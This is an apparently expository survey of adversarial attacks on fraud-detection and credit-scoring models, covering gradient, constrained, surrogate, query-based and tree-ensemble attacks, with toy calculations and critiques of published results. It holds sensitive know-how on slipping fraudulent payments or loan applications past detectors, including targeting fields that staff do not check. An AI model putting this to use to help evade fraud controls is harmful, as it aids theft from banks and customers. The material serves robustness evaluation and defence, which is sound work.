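- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. In the toy example, one halving from 0.1 to 0.05 would take u from 0.2 to 0.25, the exact optimum.
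- Auto-PGD aimed at chosen wrong labels, with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so the rounding problem does not arise.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that sees only the model's scores.

They applied it to 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier fell only from a reported 89.62% to 88.50%.

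AutoAttack is still the usual reference attack for image classifiers in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Researchers often trim it to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, uses a quarter of the test images and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and acknowledges that these changes let some borderline images withstand the attack. Plain PGD also remains common. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε with three random restarts and counts the worst result for each image.

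AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to choose the combination of attacks, and for 29 of 45 leading defences it found lower robustness than any earlier evaluation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to testing at a single ε, because one model can be more robust than another at a small budget and less robust at a large one. When they varied ε, 17 defences on one image benchmark moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. They propose plotting accuracy against ε. This seems the better choice for financial data anyway, since there is no agreed figure for how far a fraudster can move a standardised input.

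AutoAttack does not suit fraud models without modification. The denominator of its logit-based loss uses the third-highest class score, but a fraud model has only two classes. The targeted version also uses the fourth-highest score, so it does not work on three-class sentiment models such as FinBERT either. For a fraud model, an evaluator could substitute the plain difference between the two logits, but AutoAttack also does not account for linked fields.

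Simonetto and colleagues offer an attack for tabular data that runs their adaptive PGD first, then tries a slower evolutionary search on the examples where PGD fails. They argue that it should be the minimum test for any new tabular defence. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) adopted it, but some new studies of financial models still use only a short run of PGD.

### PGD on a credit model

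*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) is a preprint by a single independent researcher and should carry limited weight. The abstract mentions credit scoring and fraud detection, but the results cover only credit default, on a dataset that the preprint does not name. A table of results at different budgets is labeled "illustrative", and one entry in the reference list has a row of x's in place of its identifier.

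The model is a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The perturbation budget is 0.05 on standardised inputs, and PGD takes ten steps of 0.01, which is enough to cross the whole box of allowed perturbations from any starting point.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.7350 | 0.6584 | 0.6575 |
| Accuracy | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.743 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
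| Expected loss, notional units | 15,070.90 | 15,832.61 | 15,841.35 |

The fall in AUC is plausible, though large for such a small budget. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow normal distributions with equal variance, the fall means that each group moved about 0.16 standard deviations towards the other. A linear score with ten equally weighted, uncorrelated inputs would move by the same amount (0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16).

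PGD lowers AUC by only 0.0009 more than FGSM does, as one would expect if the network is nearly linear over so short a distance. In that case, the two attacks should also produce nearly the same altered inputs and therefore nearly the same Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. However, FGSM raises the Brier score by 0.017 and PGD raises it by 0.035. The AUC and Brier results don't strictly contradict each other, because AUC depends only on ranking, but Baviskar does not explain the difference.

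The 5% rise in expected loss is a rise in the model's forecast and does not show how the lender's actual losses would change. Baviskar computes expected loss by multiplying each borrower's probability of default by the amount owed and the share that the lender would lose. An attack on the inputs changes only the model's estimate of that probability. The forecast rises because the untargeted attack makes good borrowers look risky as well as making bad borrowers look safe, and there are usually more good borrowers. An applicant who wanted a loan would only try to lower the estimate. If many did so, the forecast would fall while actual losses rose.

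Adversarial training left the drop in AUC under PGD almost unchanged, although Baviskar claims in the abstract that it recovered a substantial part of the performance lost to the attack. The retrained model scored about 0.743 on clean data and 0.666 under PGD, a drop of 0.077, compared with 0.0775 before retraining. Both scores rose by less than 0.01. Retraining did improve calibration. The expected calibration error under PGD, which measures how far predicted probabilities stray from observed default rates, fell from 0.081 to about 0.03.

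The preprint also gives a formula for the best decision threshold, c_FN/(c_FN + c_FP), where c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN is the cost of a false negative. The numerator should be c_FP. Flagging a borrower with default probability p is worthwhile when the expected cost of approving the loan, p · c_FN, exceeds the expected cost of wrongly refusing it, (1 − p) · c_FP, so the correct threshold is c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). If a missed default costs ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, this threshold is 0.09. The printed formula gives 0.91, so a lender who used it would approve borrowers with a 90% chance of default. The mistake probably did not affect Baviskar's results, because the software finds its threshold by trying a grid of values and taking the one with the lowest cost.

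## Making gradient attacks work on transaction records

FGSM and PGD can move each input up or down by any amount within the budget, whatever happens to the other inputs. This suits pixels, but on transaction records it usually produces something that no real payment or loan could generate. Typical faults are:

- Fractional counts. FGSM might turn 3 payments today into 2.6.
- Blended categories. Models often store a category as a one-hot group, a set of columns with a 1 for the value that applies and a 0 for each of the others. With ε = 0.3, (1, 0, 0) can become (0.7, 0.3, 0.3).
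- Changes to fixed fields, such as a date of birth or last month's spending.
- Derived features that disagree with the raw records.

Loans show the last fault clearly. The monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14. If an attack cuts the loan to 9,000 at the same term and rate, the instalment must fall to 298.93. But FGSM sets the direction of each field's change from that field's own slope, so it may lower the loan and raise the instalment.

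In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran plain PGD on 4,000 Lending Club applications in the rejected class. The attack got 22.2% of them past a neural network, but none of the altered applications obeyed the dataset's rules. On records of malicious network traffic, PGD fooled the detector every time but again produced no valid records.

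Success rates that ignore validity can therefore look alarming. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports that FGSM with ε = 0.3 had an 80.7% success rate against a logistic regression on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The model's clean accuracy was 80.5%, and the two figures are also close on the other four datasets. So the attack probably flipped almost every prediction, which would have corrected the wrong ones.

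In German Credit, 15 of the 20 fields are categorical and take up 58 one-hot columns. With ε = 0.3, the column that held the 1 in each group stays at 0.7 or above and the others stay at 0.3 or below, so rounding each group to its largest entry restores the original category. The same is true for any ε below 0.5. Rounding to a valid record therefore removes whatever the attack gained from those columns.

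### Adapting the attack

Masking sets the step to zero in every field the attacker cannot change. Suppose the attacker of the earlier five-input logistic model can change only inputs 1 and 4, which have weights 1.2 and 0.5. Each unit of ε then lowers the logit by 1.7 instead of 4.0. The original logit is 1.70, so the ε needed to get the payment through rises from 0.425 to 1.0.

Scaling gives each field its own budget, which may depend on the field's standard deviation or on how easily the attacker can change it. If input 1 can move twice as far as input 4, the payment passes at ε = 1.70/(2 × 1.2 + 0.5) = 0.59, and input 1 moves by 1.17.

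The remaining steps depend on what the inputs mean. Let input 1 be the number of payments today, where one payment counts as 0.5 on the model's scale, and input 2 the number this week, where one payment counts as 0.25. Let input 4 be the amount, where −0.1 represents zero. Inputs 1 and 4 have equal budgets, and each restriction below adds to those above it.

| Restriction | Smallest ε that gets the payment through |
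|---|---|
| None | 0.425 |
| The attacker can set only inputs 1 and 4 | 1.00 |
| The amount can't fall below zero | 1.21 |
| Payments today must be a whole number | 1.50 |
| Payments this week must fall with payments today | 2.00 |

Projection enforces the limit on the amount. When input 4 reaches −0.1, it has lowered the logit by 0.25, and the remaining 1.45 must come from input 1.

Input 1 can then change only in steps of 0.5 because of rounding. Rounding a decrease of 1.21 to the nearest step gives 1.0, which leaves the logit at 0.25 and the payment flagged, so the attack has to round the decrease up to 1.5.

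The last restriction makes the attack harder because the model treats a low weekly count as suspicious. Lowering input 1 by one unit also lowers input 2 by half a unit, so the logit falls by 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Input 1 must now fall by 2.0 units, which is four payments. A gradient attack finds this net slope automatically if the software computes the weekly count from the daily one before passing both to the model.

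### Penalties and repairs

Some rules are too interdependent to enforce by clipping and rounding. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a general form that expresses every rule as an inequality g(x + δ) ≤ b, where x + δ is the altered record. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ, measured by its L2 norm, that satisfies every inequality and fools the model. An equality is written as two inequalities.

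In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried running an ordinary attack, PGD, and then repairing the record with a mathematical solver, which looked for a nearby record that obeyed the rules. This failed because the solver either found no such record within the budget or found one that no longer fooled the model.

They then built the rules into the attack with constrained PGD (C-PGD), which subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule. For a rule a ≤ b the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. When satisfying either of two rules is enough, only the smaller penalty counts. Before any rescaling of the fields, the loan of 9,000 with its old instalment of 332.14 would have a penalty of 33.21. The gradient therefore pushes the two fields back into agreement while it pushes the model towards an error.

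They also wrote an evolutionary search, MoEvA2. It starts with copies of the original record, mixes and mutates them, and keeps the versions that do best on three goals: a lower score for the rejected class, a small change, and few broken rules. The results for the Lending Club neural network, as percentages of the 4,000 applications, were:

| Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Does both |
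|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C-PGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 |
| MoEvA2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.5 |

C-PGD found valid adversarial examples for a tenth of the applications, while the search found them for nearly all. The model was therefore far more vulnerable than the gradient attack suggested. C-PGD found none for the network traffic. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to that dataset's 360 rules, whose penalties can pull the gradient in conflicting directions.

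FENCE, another gradient attack, groups linked fields into families instead of using penalties. It changes the field with the largest gradient, then updates the other fields in that family. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) counts FENCE among the attacks that handle the most kinds of constraint.

### CAPGD and CAA

The adaptive attack from the previous section, which cut one loan network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, is called Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD). It keeps C-PGD's penalties, and each step runs as follows:

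1. Take a gradient step on the loss minus the penalties, and project the result back inside the budget.
2. Blend this move with the previous one, in proportions of 75% to 25%, and project again.
3. Repair the record by recomputing every field that a formula defines, such as the instalment.
4. Save the record if its loss is the highest so far.

Like Auto-PGD, CAPGD halves the step when progress stalls. It runs from the original record and also from a random starting point.

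Simonetto and colleagues removed these features one at a time. Accuracy on the same loan network rose from 0.2% to 5.3% without the repair, to 1.6% without the random start, and to 1.1% without the adaptive step. Removing the repair had a larger effect on another loan network, TabNet, where accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. It made almost no difference on the other three datasets.

No single removal brings the network back near the 68.3% it kept under the older C-PGD. The printed step schedule suggests why C-PGD did so badly in this comparison. With ten iterations, its steps are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on, which add up to about 0.11ε if the attack scales each gradient to unit length. The attack would then have used only a ninth of its budget and hardly moved from the original loan. CAPGD's first step is 2ε.

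The two-stage attack, CAPGD followed by the evolutionary search, is called the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). Five loan networks started with 66% to 70% accuracy on the attacked records. CAA reduced the accuracy of four of them to 0.0%, 0.4%, 2.4% and 7.9%. The fifth, a design called STG that learns which inputs to ignore, still had 53.6% accuracy.

These results show that the altered loans obey Simonetto and colleagues' rules. The rules fix the 19 fields that Lending Club controls and keep the rest within the range seen in training, but an applicant might still be unable to change those remaining fields. The correct label for an altered loan is also uncertain, because the "rejected" class consists of loans that Lending Club granted and borrowers failed to repay. A smaller loan might have been repaid, in which case approving it would be correct and the altered application would not be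 an adversarial example. The altered loans were never made, so nobody can check whether they would have been repaid.

### Changing a record and changing events

All of these attacks edit a feature vector, the row of numbers that the model receives. A thief acts in the world, and the bank's software computes the vector from those actions. Researchers say these attacks work in the feature space, while the thief works in the problem space. A problem-space attack edits the object itself, such as a malware file, so its output is always feasible. According to Simonetto and colleagues, this takes more computation, and someone has to specify the permitted changes separately for each domain. Feature-space attacks are faster and more general, but depend on a complete list of rules.

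A record can satisfy every rule on the list and still be one the thief can't produce. In the toy example, the altered payment gets through if the thief has made four fewer payments that day, but the thief can't undo payments already made. The thief could wait until the count resets, but that gives the bank more time to notice and changes other inputs, such as the hour.

An action also affects more than one record. A purchase today stays in the customer's averages for the length of the time window, so it changes the score of every later payment in that period. An attack on a single row does not account for this, but a thief making several purchases would have to plan for it.

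Conversely, a change that looks large in the feature space may take little effort. One purchase at a foreign shop could change the country, the currency, the terminal's risk and the distance from home. For this reason, Gressel and colleagues argue that researchers should judge plausibility on the original data, before feature extraction (paper discussed in Dyrmishi and colleagues' 2025 review).

### What "imperceptible" means for a table

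In image research, an imperceptible change is one that people can't see. In a table, anyone who compares the original row with the altered one can see every change, but the bank never sees the original. Researchers have therefore used "imperceptible" to describe several different properties.

Attacks most commonly use a norm to keep the altered record close to the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 34 of 53 studies used a norm as an attack objective. Norms are easy to compute, but they don't account for correlations between fields. Suppose two standardised inputs, such as a customer's spending this week and this month, have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.3 has the same L2 norm, 0.42, as raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3, but the second change is much more unusual.

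The Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to the spread and correlations of the data, is 0.31 for the first change and 1.34 for the second. In their 2024 study, He and colleagues use it to check whether an altered record is statistically typical, but they measure it from the original record. A fraud that begins as an extreme outlier and moves towards the average payment would score badly while becoming more typical. The distance from the altered record to the average would be a better test of whether the record is typical.

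He and colleagues' study lists seven properties of imperceptible attacks. Four have formulas: distance, typicality, the number of fields changed, and a penalty for changing fields with little natural variation. The other three are leaving fixed fields alone, staying within realistic ranges, and respecting links between fields. These three require knowledge of the particular dataset, and the study assesses them through individual cases. The group's 2025 benchmark, TabAttackBench, measures imperceptibility only by the first four. The formulas make attacks easy to compare, but an attack can score well on all four and still produce an impossible record.

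Another approach accounts for what each change costs the attacker. Kireev and colleagues represent feasible records as points in a network, assign a cost to each permitted change, and search for the least expensive set of changes that alters the decision. They also argue that the true label need not stay the same, since an attacker who gets the desired decision with a feasible record is a threat either way. That makes sense for a lender worried about manipulation, but it abandons the usual definition of an adversarial example and would count an applicant who actually pays off a debt to win approval as adversarial.

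Finally, a change may be imperceptible because it avoids the fields that a human analyst checks. Cartella and colleagues built this idea into the norm for their attacks on fraud models. How much it matters depends on when people review the records. In the card system that the Fraud Detection Handbook describes, investigators review only the payments that score highest, so they never see the record if the attack succeeds. Cost to the thief seems a more relevant measure there than imperceptibility. Where staff review applications by hand, a strange record could reveal the attack. Simonetto and colleagues cite work with a major bank in which manual checks could stop attacks, and note that nobody had tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility against human judgement.

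### How often studies enforce realism

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in early 2025 and followed citations from the papers they found. Their 53 studies contain 61 attacks. They recorded which practical requirements each study built into its attack or tested:

| Requirement | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Any feasibility rule | 44 |
| Valid types, ranges and categories | 38 |
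| Fixed fields stay fixed | 33 |
| Linked fields agree | 28 |
| All three kinds of feasibility rule | 13 |
| The record looks plausible | 11 |
| The true label stays the same | 6 |

Of the 53 studies, 44 consider feasibility, but only a quarter of the 53 enforce all three kinds of rule, so the field is less realistic than it looks. Some of the 28 that consider linked fields rely on a generative model to learn the links from data. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

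The low count for true labels matters most for credit, where altering an applicant's circumstances can change the right decision.

Several of the reviewers designed C-PGD and CAA, and the review excludes studies that only apply existing attacks, so the reviewers are not neutral about what matters. Even so, the gaps are wide enough that other reviewers would probably reach a similar view. Only five of the 53 studies focus on finance. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out one, on credit scoring, because it measured success by the money the bank lost.

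### Taobao's fraud detector

In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked the neural network that Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, was using to detect fraud. They also tested it on real transactions, so their material was unusually good. The fraud was fake purchases, in which dishonest sellers pay people or run bots to buy their goods so that the goods look popular and move up the site's rankings.

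A fraudster can't readily change some of the detector's inputs, such as prices and suspicion scores based on past records. The others count the buyer's interactions with each category of goods, such as adding an item to the cart, normally over 30 days. The researchers let the attacker add interactions but not remove them, and limited the total number added. This avoids most of the problems above. The changes are whole numbers, the fixed inputs stay fixed, and the L1 budget limits the number of actions a bot would have to perform. A fake purchase also stays fake however much the buyer browses first, so the true label doesn't change.

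FGSM does not fit this setting because its smallest whole-number step would add an interaction in every category where doing so lowers the fraud score, while real buyers show interest in only a few categories. The researchers' one-step attack instead adds one interaction per category, starting with those that lower the score fastest, until the budget runs out. Their iterative attack adds one interaction in the best category, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

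A simplified example shows how the one-step and iterative attacks differ. The detector puts counts on a logarithmic scale, so suppose that n interactions in a category lower the logit by c · ln(1 + n), with c = 3 for books, 2 for shoes and 0.5 for toys. With three interactions to add, the one-step attack puts one in each category and lowers the logit by 5.5 × ln 2, or 3.8. The iterative attack first adds one to books, which halves the slope there to 1.5. It then adds one to shoes, where the slope is 2, and the last one to books. This lowers the logit by 3 ln 3 + 2 ln 2, or 4.7.

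A slower search attack runs the detector on each candidate change, either a single addition or a swap between categories. It needs no gradient, but an outsider would have to see the fraud score for every candidate.

Guo and colleagues trained the detector on 3 million transactions, half of them fraudulent, from the first 25 days of a 30-day period. They tested it on 300,000 from the last five days, with about one fraud for every 30 genuine purchases. Success rates come from separate samples of 1,000 frauds whose buyers had no recorded interactions and 1,000 whose buyers had some. With 30 added interactions the results were:

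| Attack | Average precision | Success, no recorded interactions | Success, some recorded interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | – | – |
| One-step | 0.787 | 13.4% | 41.0% |
| Iterative | 0.409 | 90.4% | 64.6% |
| Search | 0.238 | 97.8% | 66.4% |

A detector that ranked these purchases at random would have an average precision of about 0.03, so the detector kept some ability to find fraud even under the search attack. Guo and colleagues also tried random additions and report that they had little effect, although they don't print the figures. This control, which Fok and colleagues' study lacks, indicates that the choice of categories caused the detector's decline.

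The results for frauds with and without recorded interactions should be interpreted differently. About 67% of frauds had no recorded interactions, compared with 3.9% of genuine purchases, so an empty history was a strong sign of fraud. Adding thirty interactions makes the history look more like an ordinary shopper's, which takes little effort but changes the input a lot. Adding ten was much less effective, and the search attack then succeeded on only 19.3% of frauds with no history.

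Frauds with some history averaged 377 interactions, and Guo and colleagues describe adding 20 more as a distortion of about 5%. With that budget, the search attack succeeded on 54.1% of this group. But a third of the group had 100 interactions or fewer, so for them 20 more is an increase of at least 20%.

The researchers worked entirely in feature space. They edited the counts in recorded transactions and reran the detector, without sending bots to browse the site or place orders. Taobao's experts looked at a sample of the changes and judged them feasible for fraudulent sellers. The paper also prints part of a real script that visits unrelated items to imitate a human shopper. The experts estimated that one malicious service can generate about 200,000 visits a day. If each visit counted as an interaction, that would be enough to give more than 6,600 accounts 30 extra interactions each per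 day, and every purchase from those accounts would benefit until the interactions aged out of the window. But the simulation couldn't capture other signs that might expose a burst of automated browsing, such as its timing.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the detector on a mixture of ordinary transactions and frauds altered by the iterative attack. Average precision on unaltered data barely changed, at 0.890. It stayed at 0.859 or above under every attack they tried, including some with 50 added interactions. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain this robustness, because the search attack uses no gradients and still left average precision at 0.873 or above. But every attack tested added interactions, as the altered frauds in the training data did, so the result may not extend to other kinds of manipulation.

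Taobao has trained its deployed detector this way since its Double 11 shopping festival in November 2018. The fall to 0.238 therefore probably applies to a version the company had already replaced when the paper appeared in May 2019.

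## Attacking models whose gradients are hidden or do not exist

FGSM and PGD need the model's parameters, which a bank keeps secret. Many fraud models also have no useful gradient because they are tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees.

Suppose a toy ensemble flags a payment when the outputs of three trees add up to more than zero:

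- Tree 1 gives 1.0 if the amount is at least 200 euros, and −0.5 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 0.8 if the shop's risk is at least 0.4, and −0.4 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 0.4 if the amount is at least 120 euros, and −0.9 otherwise.

| Amount | Risk below 0.4 | Risk 0.4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Below 120 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 120 to 199.99 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 200 or above | 1.0 | 2.2 |

A payment of 250 euros at a shop with a risk of 0.6 scores 2.2. It still scores 2.2 at 249 euros, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the payment unchanged, even if the attacker has full access to the model. Yet the payment would pass at 119 euros, or at 199 euros in a safer shop.

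### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker can train a surrogate model, run a gradient attack on it, and submit the resulting adversarial examples to the target. To get labelled data for training the surrogate, the attacker may find data similar to the bank's, or send inputs to the target and use its outputs as labels.

The surrogate doesn't have to copy the target exactly. FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, so a surrogate with the right signs produces the same attack even if the sizes of its weights are wrong. With the true signs, FGSM gets the payment past the earlier logistic model, whose weights are (1.2, −0.8, 0.9, 0.5, −0.6), at ε = 0.425. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the fourth input, ε must rise to 0.57, and if it has the wrong sign for the first, to 1.06. If it is wrong about both the first and the third, the step makes the payment look slightly more suspicious.

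Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so their gradients often agree. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) identifies two main factors, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. If the target has large gradients, a small change to the input is enough to fool it, even when the direction is only roughly correct. The surrogate's complexity probably matters because a very flexible model also fits noise in its own training data, which gives it gradients the target doesn't share.

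Transfer can also fail because the target uses inputs that the surrogate lacks, such as the cardholder's history, or because its owner trained it on adversarial examples. An example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's, so some attacks let the user require that it cross the surrogate's boundary by a chosen margin.

Experiments often give the surrogate an advantage that outside attackers lack. For example, the random forest that misclassified 34 of 36 altered frauds had the same training data as the logistic regression used to alter them.

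### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target returns a score for each input, the attacker can estimate its slopes without a surrogate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, do this by moving one input a small distance h in each direction:

slope in input i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the attacker's loss, computed from the returned scores, and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. For example, if f is instead the fraud probability of the five-input model and h = 0.1, raising the first input by 0.1 gives a probability of 0.8606 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.8292. The estimated slope is 0.157, which matches the true slope to three decimals.

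Estimating each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient for n inputs takes 2n. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs and needs 24,576 queries for one step, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. ZOO therefore picks one input at random, estimates its slope, updates it and repeats, although the program handles 128 inputs at a time. Chen and colleagues report that ZOO was as effective on images as a leading white-box attack and much more effective than an attack through a surrogate.

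Estimating the full gradient of a fraud model with thirty inputs takes only 60 queries, two per input, so ten steps of PGD take 600. A researcher with a copy of the model can easily run that many, but a thief would have to make 600 payments and find a way to see the score for each.

Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, but a tree's score rarely changes over such a small step, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. In the toy ensemble, the estimate for the 250-euro payment is zero unless h exceeds 50 euros.

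### Following the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack needs only the target's decisions. It starts from any input that the target misclassifies, makes random moves that bring that input closer to the original, and keeps each move if the target still misclassifies the result. It wastes queries on rejected moves, which contribute nothing.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves as well. Their attack repeats these steps:

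1. Search between the original and the current misclassified input, halving the gap each time, until the current input lies almost on the decision boundary.
2. Try many small random moves from there and record the label after each. Add up the moves that keep the wrong label, subtract those that don't, and take the result as the direction in which to go.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step if the wrong label is lost, and return to step 1.

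Suppose a model flags a payment when a + 0.5b − 1 is positive. The original payment is (1.4, 0.8), and the attacker knows that (1.4, −2) passes. The first search finds the boundary at (1.4, −0.8), a distance of 1.6 from the original. The attacker then tests eight evenly spaced directions from that point, and the sum of those that pass points within about four degrees of the best direction. After one step of length 1.6 and another search, the distance falls to 0.82, compared with a smallest possible distance of 0.72.

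On a standard set of small photographs, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump's mathematical guarantee assumes a smooth model, so it does not cover tree ensembles. The attack can still run on them because they have a decision boundary even where they have no slope.

Chen and colleagues note that a model's owner may limit queries or treat a burst of similar ones as suspicious. They cite Google's image service, which then allowed 1,800 requests a minute. A thief testing card payments can make far fewer queries. HopSkipJump's first estimate uses 100 random moves, and near the boundary the target model flags about half of them. If the thief lost a card with every flagged payment, this estimate would use up about 50 cards.

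### Solving for the best attack on a tree ensemble

An attacker who has the trees can do better than estimate gradients. A tree ensemble divides its inputs into boxes with a constant score in each, so the best attack moves the input to the nearest box on the other side of the decision boundary. The toy ensemble has six boxes, few enough to check by hand, but real ensembles have far too many to list.

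Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed integer linear program, a type of problem for which standard solvers exist. A yes-or-no variable records whether the altered input is below each threshold, and another variable marks the active leaf, or final output, in each tree. The constraints are:

- Answers about the same field must agree. An amount below 120 is also below 200.
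- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and it must fit the answers along its branch.
- The active leaves must add up to a score on the other side of the boundary.

The solver then minimises the distance from the original. For the toy payment, the best L0 attack lowers the amount to just below 120 euros, because this changes only one field. If 100 euros and 0.4 of risk each count as one unit, this change has an L1 size of about 1.3. The best L1 attack lowers the amount to just below 200 euros and chooses a shop with a risk just below 0.4, which has an L1 size of only about 1.0.

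Unlike PGD, this method finds the smallest change that fools the model. It can also treat some feasibility rules, such as the rule for one-hot groups, as strict constraints. However, Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, although their solver could handle ordinary models. They also wrote a faster approximate attack for the L0 norm, which repeatedly changes the single field that moves the score most.

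The exact attack was tested on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. The boosted trees had an error rate of 0.25% and the random forest 0.20%, about as good as the best of the other models. But the tree ensembles took the smallest changes to fool under all four norms, so the lack of a gradient had not made them robust. Pixels can vary independently, so this result may not carry over to fraud records with linked fields.

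Speed has remained a concern, since a bank that tests a model on thousands of frauds has to solve a similar problem each time. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) addresses this. An exact attack requires knowing every threshold and leaf value in the model, so it suits a bank testing its own model or an attacker who has trained a surrogate.

### Sony's test on a credit model and a production system

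Cartella et al. (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, applied the Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO attacks to boosted trees. They used the German Credit loan data and treated its 300 rejected applications as frauds. The model flagged applications with risk scores above 0.192 and caught 82 of the frauds in the test set, a recall of 91%.

The standard attack software had a success rate of 0% because it used a threshold of 0.5. It stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, when the model was still rejecting the application. With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time.

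They then added rules for valid data types, fixed four fields that an applicant can't change, and replaced the usual norm. The new norm multiplies the change in each field by a weight:

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

Here h is 1 if staff are likely to check the field and 0 if not, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are constants. With both constants at 0.5, the weights are:

| | Important to the model (v = 0.8) | Less important (v = 0.2) |
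|---|---|---|
| Staff check the field | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Staff ignore the field | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The attack therefore prefers fields that influence the model but that nobody looks at. The researchers assumed that staff would check ten of the twenty fields. Across all the altered applications, the number of changes to checked fields was:

| | Boundary | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | 592 | 554 | 159 |
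| New norm | 214 | 465 | 133 |
| New norm, four fields fixed | 228 | 418 | 153 |

The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of norm. ZOO with the usual norm changed fewer checked fields than either of the other attacks did with the new norm. The study does not state the value of h, so it is unclear how ZOO found usable slopes in a tree model.

The 100% success rate is expected, because Boundary and HopSkipJump start from an application that the model accepts and never leave the accepted side. Without a limit on the size of the change, they succeed whenever such a starting point exists. The change may also alter the true label. In the study's only printed example, the model accepts a loan after the applicant's checking-account status is changed, which may be a real difference in risk.

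The researchers also tested a production system used for a different task, which they kept confidential. They trained a surrogate, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%).

The two success rates come from different data and models, so the gap between them does not measure the loss from transfer. But the attacks also differed in ways that would produce a gap. Offline, the software could query the target until it succeeded. In production, the researchers had to rely on the surrogate, and an attack that minimises distance stops just past the surrogate's boundary. The falling scores suggest that many changes went in the right direction but not far enough. Cartella and colleagues planned to add a margin by aiming for a lower score.

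The sample is also small, and six out of 44 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The study reports no comparison with random changes. It still shows that altered frauds could pass a deployed system in 2021.

### What a card thief can see and try

Card thieves have fewer resources than Sony's researchers had. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that the usual black-box attacks assume access to information and a number of attempts that card thieves don't have.

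A thief can't see many of the model's inputs, such as the cardholder's average spending or the recent fraud rate at a terminal. Each card has its own history, so a payment that passes on one card may fail on another. An attack such as HopSkipJump probes the decision boundary around a single record, and that boundary would be different for each new card.

Attempts are also expensive, because a stolen card costs money and the bank may block it after one suspicious payment. Automatic checks limit how quickly the thief can use the card. An approved payment does not reliably show that the attack worked, because an investigator may block the card hours later. What the thief has learned also goes out of date when the bank retrains its model.

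The same limits make surrogates hard to build. Earlier attacks on BankSealer, a fraud detection system for online banking, used surrogates trained on old data or data from another bank. But they required the thief to have put malware on the victim's device to read past transactions, which is much harder than stealing a card. Lunghi and colleagues concede that a thief with unlimited cards could overcome most of these obstacles by using each card once. They do not determine how many cards would be enough.

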